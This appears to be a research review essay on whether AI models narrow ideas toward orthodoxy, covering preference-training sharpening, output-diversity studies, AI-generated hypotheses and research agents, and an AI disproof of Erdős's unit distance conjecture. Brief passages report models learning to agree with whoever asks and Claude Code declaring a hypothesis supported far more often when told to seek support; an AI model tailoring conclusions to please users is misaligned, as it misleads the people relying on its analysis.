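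4. Putting in the reward from the first step turns the familiarity term into another power of p(y):

 π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y) / β)

So γ = 1 + α/β. If two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels because it is the same for both, which leaves the sharpening formula. When α and β are equal, γ is 2 and the minority view falls from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent, as before. Sharpening gets stronger if raters care more about familiarity or if developers let the model move further from its starting point.

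A minority answer can still overtake the majority one if it is good enough, but the bias increases the advantage in quality it needs. With γ = 2, it needs twice the advantage it would need without the bias. Familiarity can influence the outcome more in open questions, where raters can't easily tell which answer is better.

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although in one of them the preferences came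 from GPT-4 rather than people.

This is good evidence that ratings and typicality are correlated, but weaker evidence of a bias. Raters may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and clear writing may well be more typical. The estimate of 0.57 also can't go directly into the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is far larger in magnitude for a long answer. The derivation also assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real training may not do. And raters who prefer familiar prose don't necessarily prefer orthodox claims, since unorthodox claims can be written in ordinary sentences.

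Disagreement among raters leads to sharpening by another route. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with the same kind of penalty, the best attainable model weights each of two answers by the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the original model is evenly split, 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A, and β is 0.1. The odds on A become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model gives A more than 98 per cent of the time. Here the raters need no bias at all. A modest majority is enough. (Ratings can also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking, which may pull it away from the consensus.)

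### Ratings are not the whole cause

Zhang and colleagues' own figures don't fit very well with ratings being the main cause, because about 70 per cent of the loss of variety happened before training on ratings began. They measured how much a model's poems differed from one another at successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly released model family. The original model scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and to 10.8 per cent after training on ratings, in the form of pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

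Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined the question in more detail with Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Three lines of the model start from the same base. "Think" is trained to reason at length, "Instruct" is trained to answer directly, and "RL-Zero" is trained with reinforcement learning without a prior imitation stage. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

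| Line | Imitating examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other models. The Instruct line learned from several sources and lost less variety at that stage, although it started from the already narrowed Think model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data matters more than earlier work had assumed. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the two lines also differ in other ways. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, which suggests that training with rewards from automatic checks need not narrow a model much.

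Other models behave differently. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, diversity fell at every stage, including the last, which used automatically checked rewards. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues identify a cause unrelated to ratings. They found that the hidden markers that organise a chat into turns make answers more alike, even at high temperature.

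Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because wrong answers vary and a model that makes fewer mistakes becomes more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a narrowing among correct answers by looking at correct answers alone. That narrowing accounted for 38 per cent of the drop in variety on a programming test and 83 per cent on a test of following detailed instructions. In the final models, vocabulary and phrasing often stayed varied while the meaning converged, so a reader who judged by style could easily miss the change.

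None of this directly shows what happens to a minority view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran the most relevant experiment. They used everyday dilemmas on which cultures differ, covering six value dimensions, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. For each dimension, they trained copies of a model towards one side or the other while holding everything else fixed. They used GPT-4.1 mini and models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 families.

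Early in the first pass through the imitation examples, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including dilemmas about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. With more training, the models also became worse at giving the opposing answer when explicitly prompted to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view. Training the model on this identification task alone restored much of the lost ability and left its default answers mostly unchanged.

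The second loss is more serious for someone with an unorthodox idea. A user can ask for the other view when a model favours the established one by default, but asking does not help if the model can no longer represent the other view faithfully. The experiment shows that one-sided post-training can cause both losses. It does not show how far they occur in commercial models, because developers of those models combine many training signals and the dilemmas in the experiment concerned values, not scientific theories.

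### Different models, similar answers

A user who suspects that one model tends to give the established answer might try another. The best-known study of whether this helps is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer from people's conversations with a chatbot, then put 100 of them to more than 70 models. They reported 25 models in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

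The researchers then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the answers were. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and sometimes produced the same phrases. Two models returned an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family.

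These numbers are less dramatic than they look. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reanalyses many of the original answers and measures how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. The typical score is 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers share a topic, a format and a chatbot's tone. The lowest average between models, 0.71, is therefore about what two answers with different ideas would score. Some convergence remains after this correction, because the original study's pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

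The most famous example, in which models were asked for a metaphor about time, also needs correcting. The models gave one dominant idea and many rare ones, much like the 90/10 split in the earlier example, although their answers had seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When the critics had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original study's answers, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. In a new set of answers from 15 more recent models, a river appeared in 80.5 per cent. The critics also found that rewording the prompt lowered the share of the most common idea, so the models could still produce the alternatives.

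The cause of that pattern is unclear. Sharpening could explain it, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that faithfully copied human habits would also say "river" most of the time. Separating these explanations would require collecting people's answers to the same prompt. Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests did include people and found that the models' responses were more alike than people's. This makes real convergence more likely, though the tests used different tasks.

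Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and the spread of AI-written text into training data as possible causes, but don't claim to know the cause. The automated raters used in post-training may also contribute. The study had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that these raters agreed less well with people when several answers were about equally good. Such a rater can score one of these answers higher for no reason that people would recognise. If developers use similar raters, their models could come to favour the same answers, but the study did not test this.

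### Famous papers and famous physicists

Scientific references offer a more direct measure of what models repeat, because researchers can count how often each paper has been cited. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 papers from 1999 to 2021. For each paper, they asked for as many relevant references as it had, 274,951 in all. The model had no search tool, so it had to answer from memory.

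Only about 43 per cent of the model's suggestions matched a real publication in the researchers' database. Of those, about 90 per cent were in the most-cited tenth of publications for their field and year. More than 60 per cent were in the top hundredth, over twice the share among the references the papers' authors had chosen. The gap persisted when the researchers compared the model's real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited references. Sociologists of science call this kind of advantage the Matthew effect, in which well-known work attracts still more attention.

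The suggested references were about as close in subject to each paper as its own references were, and they included fewer self-citations. The models probably favour famous papers because those titles appear in thousands of reference lists, while an obscure paper's title appears in only a handful. A model that has only partly learned an obscure title will often get it wrong, and the incorrect title is then left out of the count because no such paper exists. But Algaba and colleagues did not vary how often a title appeared in training, so their study documents the pattern without proving that frequency causes it.

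Highly cited papers aren't always orthodox, since papers that overturn a field often become its most cited works. A model that favours highly cited papers can therefore recommend dissent that succeeded while passing over dissent that has yet to succeed. The study also provides little evidence about products that look papers up before they answer. Algaba and colleagues left search out because they expected search-based tools to affect citations much as existing academic search engines do. A search tool can still favour famous work if it ranks results by citations, but that bias comes more from the search tool than from the model's memory.

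Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for profiles of 100,000 physicists and checked the research areas, affiliations and collaborators. The models were more likely to recognise physicists whose work had been cited more, and their answers agreed most for physicists with over 10,000 citations. Among physicists with similar citation records and at similar career stages, the models recognised women less often than men. They also recognised researchers in Asia, Africa and South America less often than those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania. Wikipedia's coverage showed no significant gender gap after the same adjustments, so the models' gender gap was not simply copied from Wikipedia.

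Models were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to recognise physicists with a Wikipedia page than comparable physicists without one. To better test whether the pages caused this difference, Liu and colleagues found 53 physicists whose pages volunteers had created between October 2023, when the training data for Claude 3 ended, and April 2024, when the data for Claude 3.5 ended. A new page raised the chance of recognition by an estimated 27 percentage points relative to similar physicists, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

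This is the best causal evidence on recall of scientists, but it may not isolate the effect of the encyclopedia. Volunteers often create a page in response to an event, such as a prize or a much-discussed result, that also produces news stories and other pages that could have entered the training data. The 27 points may therefore partly reflect this other coverage. Either way, the models were more likely to recognise physicists about whom other people had recently written more.

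## Are AI-generated research ideas less novel or less varied than human ones?

A model that remembers famous papers best might still combine them into something new. In the best-known early test of this, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote project ideas, and others rated those ideas alongside a language model's without knowing which were which. On average, the reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the researchers' ideas.

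The AI ideas lost their lead once researchers carried them out. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and co-authors randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper. When other experts reviewed the papers, scores had dropped much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. An untested idea may seem original partly because nobody has yet found out why it doesn't work.

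In the first study, the model also repeated itself often. It generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The reviewers saw only some of the remaining ideas, so their ratings did not reflect this repetition.

These studies used a 2024 model and covered one field, where an idea is usually a method to try. Later studies are much broader, but their measures of novelty and variety are easy to confuse.

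### What scientists made of AI hypotheses about their own puzzles

Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues ran a much larger survey, reported in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They began with 121,640 preprints (papers researchers post online themselves, often before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, some background facts and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded puzzles and background facts that came too close to the authors' answer, then gave the rest to 26 models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.

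Each paper's authors then received five AI-generated hypotheses, chosen to differ clearly from one another. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. In all, 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Few people could judge these hypotheses better than the scientists surveyed, who had worked on the same puzzles. But they knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they did not rate their own ideas on the same scale. The survey therefore cannot show whether AI hypotheses are less novel than human ones. It is better evidence of which AI hypotheses scientists would take up.

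Scientists mostly wanted hypotheses that were likely to be true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, willingness to pursue it was higher by 0.31 points, other things being equal. A point of feasibility was worth 0.13 and a point of novelty 0.12. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they considered more probable and more feasible but less novel. So even if a model offers an unorthodox idea among five, the scientist who asked may well choose a familiar one. (The survey recorded what people said they would pursue, which may differ from what they go on to do.)

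Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue AI hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses' novelty, feasibility and probability much as everyone else did. Their reluctance seems to come from something other than the quality of the ideas, perhaps from knowing that a machine produced them.

The AI hypotheses got their lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because social scientists work with several competing theories, so a model has no settled view to reproduce. If so, models do better in fields that have a paradigm, as expected if they learn from the literature. However, the differences were small, and scientists in different fields may use the rating scale differently.

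### AI judges are generous, especially to AI

Experts' time is expensive, so many studies use a language model or a formula to score novelty. Bao and colleagues had enough ratings from scientists to check how well this works. They gave three AI judges the same instructions as the scientists. The correlation between the judges' scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the range, while scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely changed this.

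In a separate test, two AI judges rated both the authors' own hypotheses and the models'. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. The scientists' ratings do not support this preference. An AI judge may use criteria for originality similar to those of the model that generated the hypotheses.

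Formulas did no better when Bao and colleagues tested whether they could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. Measures based on word overlap and embedding distance were right about as often as chance. Two texts can differ greatly in meaning without an expert finding either one original, so embedding distance is better suited to measuring variety than novelty.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, picking the more novel hypothesis up to 69 per cent of the time. Two independent reviewers of conference papers agreed about which of two papers was better 61 per cent of the time. The tasks differ, but the comparison shows that experts disagree about such judgements, so nobody should expect a perfect score from a model. A model trained this way also learns the preferences of today's scientists, so if their taste is conservative,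 its scores will be too.

### Reasoning models vary their hypotheses but rarely bet on "no effect"

Bao and colleagues found that 19 ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, produced similar hypotheses, while seven reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, produced much more varied ones. They represented each hypothesis as an arrow from the puzzle to the proposed answer and calculated how much the arrows varied. On one version of this measure, the spread was 0.15 for the reasoning models and 0.09 for the others. They found no significant difference between the reasoning models and human authors.

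This is the strongest evidence that the sameness reported in "Artificial Hivemind" is not inevitable. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, especially with only seven reasoning models. Each model also answered each puzzle only once, so a thousand scientists who asked the same model about the same puzzle might still get much the same hypothesis.

Unlike the human authors, all 26 models hardly ever proposed a null hypothesis. The researchers counted a hypothesis as null only if its author expected to find no effect, which excluded the formal "no difference" hypothesis that statisticians set up in order to reject it.

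One of their examples concerns the mix of political content in people's social media feeds. The human authors predicted that changing the mix for six months would not affect users' feelings about the opposing party, because those feelings rest on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would make users warmer towards the other side. The reasoning model o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan users were. Both models' hypotheses are sensible, and both imply that the mix of content affects users' feelings.

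Human authors proposed a null, meaning a hypothesis of no effect, in 0.8 per cent of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4 per cent. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors proposed a null, none of the 26 models did.

The gap is small in absolute terms, but a missing effect can count heavily against a theory. Nineteenth-century physicists who thought light was a wave supposed that it travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, expecting to find them, but did not. Scientists can discover an absence they didn't predict if someone runs the experiment and reports the result.

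The shortage of null results in journals may explain part of the models' behaviour. Post-training may also explain some of it, but the evidence is inconsistent. After post-training, Qwen3-4B proposed 71 per cent fewer nulls and Ministral-3B 91 per cent fewer, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3 per cent more.

The prompt is another possible cause. It asked for hypotheses that were "publishable" as well as novel, which may have steered the models away from null hypotheses. The human authors also had the advantage of writing their papers after seeing their results, so some of their null hypotheses may have started out as findings. These doubts concern the size of the gap more than its existence. The gap also appeared when the models read fuller introductions or could search the web.

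### Fewer null statements in 39 million papers

If researchers now get more of their hypotheses from AI, null statements (reports that some effect, difference or relationship was absent) might become rarer in published work. Bao and colleagues looked for such a decline by checking every sentence in the abstracts of 38.9 million medicine and social science papers from 2010 to 2025.

Over the whole period, about 74 per cent of abstracts in medicine and 77 per cent in social science contained no such statement. The share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, perhaps because reformers had persuaded scientists to register studies in advance and report failures. It then rose sharply in both fields, especially in medicine, where researchers use AI more.

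The average position of each field's papers in embedding space also moved faster after 2022. In medicine, papers first spread slightly farther from that average and then moved closer together.

The timing fits the survey but doesn't prove that AI was the cause. The researchers did not know which authors had used a language model, and other things changed in science after 2022, including the topics people studied after the pandemic. When the researchers had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the share of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone probably doesn't delete them. It is also impossible to tell from an abstract whether a null statement began as a prediction or as a result.

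The researchers illustrate a possible consequence with a simulation in which knowledge peaks at a moderate level of AI use. The peak occurs because they assumed that the benefit of extra studies levels off while shared errors and missing null results keep adding up. They did not fit the simulation to data.

### Ideas that stay near their starting papers

Human authors had supplied the puzzles in the survey, but Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, let AI systems choose the question as well as the answer. They divided the literature into research areas and selected 155, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind power. They then drew 11,520 sets of five related "seed papers" from these areas, all published between 2020 and 2025. Five AI systems, each run on five language models in turn, read the titles and abstracts and proposed a research project.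 All but the simplest system could search for more papers. The systems produced 219,655 usable ideas.

An AI model reduced every idea and every human paper to its research question and method, which removed much of the difference in writing style. Tang and Yang then converted these summaries into embeddings and calculated two quantities:

breadth = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of ideas in a research area

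distance = 1 − similarity between an idea and the average of its five seed papers

Breadth measures diversity, and distance roughly measures novelty. The researchers compared the AI ideas with the seed papers on breadth, and with "follow-on" papers on distance. Follow-on papers came out the next year and cited at least one seed paper.

| System | How it develops an idea | Breadth | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
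| Zero-shot | Answers a single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | Criticises and revises its own idea | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | Plans problem, method and experiment in turn | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | Two agents discuss a plan | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | Competing hypotheses enter a tournament | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| All AI ideas | | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Human papers | | 0.599 | 0.410 |

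The AI ideas were therefore about 7.5 per cent less spread out than the human papers and about 21 per cent closer to their starting point. They were closer to it in all twelve fields, and less spread out in all except mathematics, where they were slightly more spread out but the difference was not significant.

Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from the seed papers and also the most alike. Its prompts may explain both. They instruct the agents to make each new output very different from the last, but they also ask for a plan that specifies "what machine learning models to use and implement". The developers built the system for machine-learning research, but here it also received papers on egg-cell maturation and forest governance. A plan to apply machine learning to forest governance would be far from its seed papers but similar to many other plans. The prompts cannot be the whole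 explanation, though, because the zero-shot prompt has no such instruction and its ideas were nearly as uniform.

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, produced less varied ideas than the matching human papers, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585. This gap was wider than for any of the four smaller open models. To save money, Tang and Yang ran GPT-5.4 only on a sample of papers from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about the newest systems. Still, it counts against the assumption that better models will automatically produce more varied ideas.

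### Is the human baseline fair?

The agents had to start from five papers, and the human researchers did not. This restriction may have affected the results, but similarity among ideas with the same seed papers cannot explain the whole 7.5 per cent gap in breadth. For each research area and year, the open models produced about 400 ideas from 20 sets of seed papers, so each idea shared its seeds with about 19 others. Such pairs made up fewer than 5 per cent of the total. Even if every idea had been identical to those 19, the average distance would have fallen by less than 5 per cent.

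The seeds may also have reduced breadth through averaging. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie somewhere between them, and so nearer the middle of the research area than a single paper does. The comparison can't separate this effect from a real lack of range.

The baseline for distance is much less fair. A follow-on paper had to cite only one of the five seeds, and the citation could be incidental. A heart disease study, for example, might cite a seed paper for one statistical method and have nothing else in common with it. That study would count as far from the seeds, though the research may never have started from them. The agents, meanwhile, were told to build on the literature they were given. A fairer test would give human researchers the same five abstracts and ask them for an idea.

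Distance also varied more among types of AI system than between AI and people. It ranged from 0.265 to 0.382 across the five systems, a span of 0.117, while the average AI idea and the average human paper differed by 0.088. An apparent limit of AI may partly result from how developers set it up.

Tang and Yang also listed the most common topics in each field the following year. The AI ideas covered 28.5 per cent of them, while the follow-on papers covered 36.5 per cent. This measures how well ideas anticipate where a field is going, so an unorthodox idea would score badly.

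They also estimated how often other scientists might cite each idea. The AI ideas scored 0.387 and the follow-on papers 0.492. But they scored an AI idea by the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, and a human paper by its own citations. When they tested the method on papers whose citations were known, the correlation was only about 0.16, so the scores are weak evidence of an idea's likely influence.

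### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang had a model compare each AI-generated idea with its five seed papers. The model judged that 90.4 per cent of the ideas introduced a new method, but only 10.5 per cent introduced a new research question. In Kuhn's terms, the agents were nearly always puzzle-solving, because they worked on questions that others had already posed. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in the natural sciences.

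The same is true of most scientists. Tang and Yang do not give the same percentages for the human follow-on papers, so their figures do not show that people do better. A second study makes that comparison in a much narrower area.

For *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 AI agents do research for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People in 35 laboratories chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

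The researchers looked closely at continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. They compared the agents' 125 main studies on the subject with 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted. Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, phenomenon, benchmark or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. The human papers were also more likely to offer a solution that beat the best existing one (76 per cent, compared with 11 per cent). Most of the agents' studies went no further than diagnosing a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves.

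Part of this gap comes from selection. Conference reviewers look for novelty, and no comparable committee had filtered the agents' studies. Suppose people submit 1,000 papers, and 200 of them introduce something new. If reviewers accept 180 of those 200 and 20 of the other 800, then 90 per cent of the accepted papers will introduce something new, compared with 20 per cent of the submissions. Real reviewers are far less consistent than that, as the 61 per cent agreement rate suggests, so selection probably can't account for the full difference. But the figures don't show that human researchers in general are four or five times as inventive as the agents.

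A comparison with less selective human work found a much smaller gap. Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' papers and 202 similar human preprints on a ten-point scale, with author names removed. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for keeping claims in line with evidence. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a strict procedure for repeating experiments. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were no better than the human ones.

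These scores come from AI judges, which the same project gives reasons to distrust. The researchers tried 21 AI-judge set-ups, and every one failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. If AI judges overrate the novelty of AI work, as Bao and colleagues found, the true gap may be larger than 0.39 points.

The agents readily reported negative results, claiming support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6 per cent of their studies. Once negative findings earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. An AI system that rarely predicts "no effect" may still report it readily if the people in charge reward this. But the agents often overstated what they had found. In 68 per cent of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated a statistically non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. Human authors make the same mistake. Bao and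 colleagues cite a study of three leading psychology journals in which authors concluded from 72 per cent of such findings that the effect was absent.

Contact between agents could also reduce variety. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader and explored less. People do this too, but it means a thousand agents may search less widely than one would expect from their number.

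### When somebody else has set the question

AI systems look much better when the question is already fixed. In a well-known project, 73 human teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams chose different measures, countries and statistical models, and reached conflicting answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each one 20 times from scratch.

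The 20 runs did not look alike, which counts against the idea that AI makes everyone analyse data in the same way. Codex tried about 18 versions of the analysis per run, roughly as many as a typical human team, and Claude Code tried about 53. No agent's analysis exactly matched a human one, although the agents could search the web. The agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human teams', and in both groups most could not be distinguished from zero.

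Counting versions can overstate variety, since many may be minor variations on one approach. Codex used ordinary least squares, a basic statistical technique, in 95 per cent of its runs and never used a common alternative. When asked for an overall score of support for social policy, both agents seem to have used a more uniform set of survey questions than people did. Even so, the study is good evidence that AI agents need not settle on one standard method.

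Claude Code's conclusions changed with its instructions, even though its methods were varied. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent. A user who wants the accepted view confirmed could probably get that answer even from a competent analysis with varied methods.

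Another test concerns the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight problems from AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. A model or a human expert decided what to try, and the same AI programmer always wrote and ran the code, so that skill at coding made no difference. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and kept the best human attempt. They then calculated:

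compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed, for the same score

If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The figure is uncertain because there were so few tasks, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The whole range is above 1, so the model seems to have chosen experiments more efficiently than the best of the recruited experts.

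Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test leaves out picking problems, because every problem was supplied with a score to improve. They also chose tasks that give quick, clear feedback. An experimenter can do very well on such tasks without knowing which problems matter.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, came closer to testing that missing ability. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. When the models ranked their proposals, their top choice was no more likely to be the best than the first one they had written down. The study had no human comparison group, so people might do just as badly, and the auditors were themselves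 AI models. Still, the study suggests that a model can produce a promising experiment without being able to pick it out.

### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we ask what the researchers had already decided before the AI began.

| Study | Decided in advance | Left to the AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Society of AI Scientists" | Broad topic | The whole study | Accepted conference papers |
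| Tang and Yang | Five starting papers | Question and method | Published papers |
| Bao and colleagues | Puzzle and background | Hypothesis | The authors who set the puzzle |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Question and data | Analysis | 20 research teams |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Problem and scoring rule | Experiments | Best expert attempt |

The AI systems compared badly with people in the first two rows and well in the last two. A likely explanation is that a precise problem gives an AI system something to search for and a way to measure its progress. An open topic provides neither, so the system falls back on questions that resemble those in the text it has read. Weak opponents don't explain the success in the last row, because the model had to beat the best expert on each task.

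This may also explain why reasoning models matched human variety in the survey while GPT-5.4 fell short of it in Tang and Yang's study. Thousands of human authors supplied the survey's puzzles, and a model can give varied answers to other people's questions but still choose a narrow range of questions itself. The two studies also used different models and measures, which may explain the difference instead.

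The age of the models also matters. The survey used older models, such as GPT-4o and o3, and four of the five in Tang and Yang's study were small open ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reasonably argue that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. On the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier of leading models doubled about every three months after December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, took more than 14 months to double. The models' speed at finding good solutions was improving faster than their ability to find excellent ones.

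Gusev and Bernal Neira also tested the open-ended case by giving groups of current agents a field or topic and telling them to make progress, without suggesting any ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so many notes, proofs and draft papers that the researchers estimated a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Much of the work was incremental, but they point out that most of what a working scientist produces is incremental too.

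## Can AI systems overturn what experts believe?

In mathematics, AI systems have shown that experts were wrong about questions they had studied for decades. The best-documented case is a problem about points on a plane.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, since each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

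Shrinking the grid improves on this. Because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², each point well inside a large grid has twelve others at a distance of exactly 5. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and the grid has about 6n unit pairs. A distance of √65 gives sixteen neighbours, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Erdős used numbers with as many such sums as possible and reached

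number of pairs ≈ n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. Most experts agreed, partly because nobody had improved on the grid. Mathematicians had also proved that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. The best upper limit they could prove for ordinary distance, about n^(4/3), dated from 1984 and left plenty of room for a surprise.

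In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the guaranteed number of neighbours per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10^21, which is too slow to notice by plotting points on a computer.

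The proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary integers. Leaving out many details, it goes like this.

1. Treat each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The grid is now a number system, and there are many others like it.
2. Choose larger and larger systems, in which each number has f coordinates and each coordinate is itself a point in a plane.
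3. In each system, find many numbers whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these to any other number moves it by exactly one unit in each plane.
4. Keep only the numbers that lie within a fixed distance of the origin in every coordinate, and plot their first coordinates. Different numbers give different points, and the steps of length 1 stay that length.

The gain comes from the number of points and the number of neighbours per point growing together. Suppose each additional coordinate multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 2. With f coordinates there are 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each, and 2^f is about the 0.1 power of 1,000^f, so δ would be about 0.1 however large f became. The real factors are much less favourable, but they also produce an exponent that doesn't approach zero as f grows.

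### Why people had missed it

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked and simplified the proof and recorded their reactions in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They trace most of the ingredients to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar method to find the special numbers in step 3, and Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that suitable number systems exist. The new idea was to let the number system grow while keeping the primes fixed, whereas Erdős had kept the system fixed and used more and more primes.

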